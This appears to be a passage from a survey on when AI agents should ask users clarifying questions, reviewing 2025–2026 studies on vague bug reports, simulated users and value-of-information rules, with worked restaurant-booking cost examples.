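In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested letting coding agents ask questions. They had GPT-4o write vaguer versions of 500 reports of real software faults. An agent then got the full report, the vague one, or the vague one with a simulated user to question. The simulated user had the full report and told the agent when the report didn't contain the answer.

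When the agents had to ask questions, their success on vague reports rose by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. These gains are probably larger than they would be in real projects, because the rewritten reports contained less code and fewer error messages than naturally vague ones. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, although agents asked about this in only a minority of cases.

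The agents almost never asked questions unless instructed to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave each agent either a complete or a vague report and let it choose whether to ask. The table shows the percentage of vague reports the agents failed to ask about ("missed") and the percentage of complete reports they asked about ("needless").

| Model | Mild prompt: missed | Mild prompt: needless | Strong prompt: missed | Strong prompt: needless |
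|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

For Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1, stronger encouragement to ask mainly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds. The figures for failing to ask may be somewhat too high, because the test counted only questions in the first three turns, and an agent might reasonably look through the code before asking. Claude Sonnet 4 often looked through the code first when it had to ask. It needed about four questions per task to learn nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

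All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. The newest study, *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), covers 341 larger jobs that require an agent to build a whole game, app or website from a vague idea. Six models questioned a simulated user, wrote a requirements document, and then built the software. Asking questions improved both the document and the code.

The models that asked the most effective questions didn't always write the best documents. An agent can get the right answer and then leave it out or combine it badly with the rest, so asking doesn't prevent the failures seen in conversations where the request arrives piece by piece. Results also depended on the user. Conversations with an expert were short and productive, while those with a vague user were long and yielded little. Users who changed their minds often brought up new requirements late, so a round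 of questions at the start would have missed them.

### Which questions help

Asking users more questions doesn't reliably improve an agent's results. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from bug reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then examined which details mattered most and which questions a user could answer.

Information about the error, such as the exact message, seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to make the repair. A description of what the program should do instead mattered less, though the sample was too small to be sure of this order. The questions users could answer tended to be about things they can observe, such as the web address in an error message, and few users could describe the internal state of a program's cache.

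The researchers used both findings to train a small model to ask questions before the agent starts work. The agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with the small model's questions, the same as with GPT-5's. The small model asked 3.0 questions per task, and GPT-5 asked 5.1. A question counted as "answerable" if the original report contained the answer, but a real user might know more or less than that.

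### Training agents with simulated users

Other groups train the agent itself on conversations with simulated users. *UserRL* (2025) provides eight practice environments for this. In its experiments, models had to learn from examples of good conversations before they could improve by trial and error. Scoring whole conversations then worked better than finely grading each turn, which fits the reasoning behind CollabLLM. The trained models also did well with simulated users not seen in training and, in some tests, with real people.

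Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, reward an agent for completing the task, asking questions that are easy for the user to answer, and following that user's preferences. On software repairs and difficult searches, the trained agents scored 16.7 points higher on average than strong existing models, including GPT-5. The comparison favours the trained agents because they, unlike GPT-5, were trained for these goals. Any such training risks adapting the agent to the habits of a simulated user, who may be more patient and better informed than a real one.

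An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking the user. In *TOM-SWE* (2025), a second agent studies a programmer's past sessions, and the coding agent can consult it about what that programmer probably wants. This could supply a standing preference that the programmer no longer mentions, such as a favourite testing tool, but not a wish that is new today. The coding agent may also treat a guess from old sessions as if the programmer had just confirmed it.

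### When a question is worth the interruption

Users need time to answer an agent's question and then return to what they were doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) draws on older research into interruptions at work, which found that their effect depends on when they come and that people need time to recover from badly timed ones. A question in the first minute, while the user is still at the keyboard, therefore disrupts the user little. The same question two hours later may interrupt a meeting, or go unanswered while the agent is idle.

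The agent that was unsure whether "four" meant people or o'clock had to weigh the average cost of guessing against the cost of a question. As a formula, it should ask if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is what a wrong guess would cost the user, and c is the cost of the question. Suppose an agent has found a table and there is a 10% chance that it has the wrong evening. A question costs the user about $1 worth of attention. If the restaurant allows free cancellation, a wrong booking costs perhaps $5 in time and annoyance, so guessing costs 10% of $5, or $0.50, on average. The agent should book. If the restaurant takes a deposit of $200 that it won't return, guessing costs $20 on average, and the agent should ask.

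The agent is equally sure of the date in both cases, but the decision changes because the second mistake can't be undone. Under the rule, a question becomes worthwhile when the agent's doubt reaches c divided by L. The table includes a case in which the user is busy and a question costs them $10.

| Action | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of error exceeds (question costs $1) | Ask if the chance of error exceeds (question costs $10) |
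|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a restaurant in the chat | $1 | Never worth asking | Never worth asking |
| Book with free cancellation | $5 | 20% | Never worth asking |
| Pay a deposit that the restaurant keeps | $200 | 0.5% | 5% |

The middle row assumes that the user notices a wrong booking in time to cancel it. If they only find out on the night, free cancellation doesn't help and the loss is much larger than $5.

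*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of the rule. The agent estimates the value of its best action now, V(now), and the average value of its best action after hearing the answer, V(after). It asks the question if V(after) − V(now) > c. When the answer is certain to settle the matter, the difference is p × L, which gives the simple rule. If the user has only an even chance of knowing the answer, the question is worth half as much.

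Many systems instead ask the user a question whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared their method with alternatives on guessing an animal (worth 1 point), diagnosing an illness (worth 10), choosing flights, and shopping. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand for each condition. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are both now old.

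Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that the user may correct the agent without waiting for a question. A draft the user can easily fix works much like a question, because the correction tells the agent what the user wants. Their agent lists several things the user might mean, predicts how the user would answer a question and how they would correct a first attempt, and compares the two. When corrections took little effort, it often found no benefit in asking first.

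In a test of household tasks such as preparing a meal to someone's taste, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask satisfied 44%, while asking roughly five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked scored about six points lower than the new agent. Better questions may not explain all of the improvement, because the new agent also weighs several possible actions before choosing one. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort, so longer reasoning doesn't by itself lead a model to check with the user.

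The weak point of all these calculations is p, which the model has to estimate itself. For the deposit, the agent should go ahead only if it is more than 99.5% sure. A model that overlooks missing details in a fifth of vague reports can't judge its own certainty that finely. A fixed rule to confirm anything expensive and irreversible is safer than an estimate. The formula also doesn't apply when the user has kept a decision for themselves, as in the inbox test. The agent then has no permission to act, however sure it is of what the user would choose.
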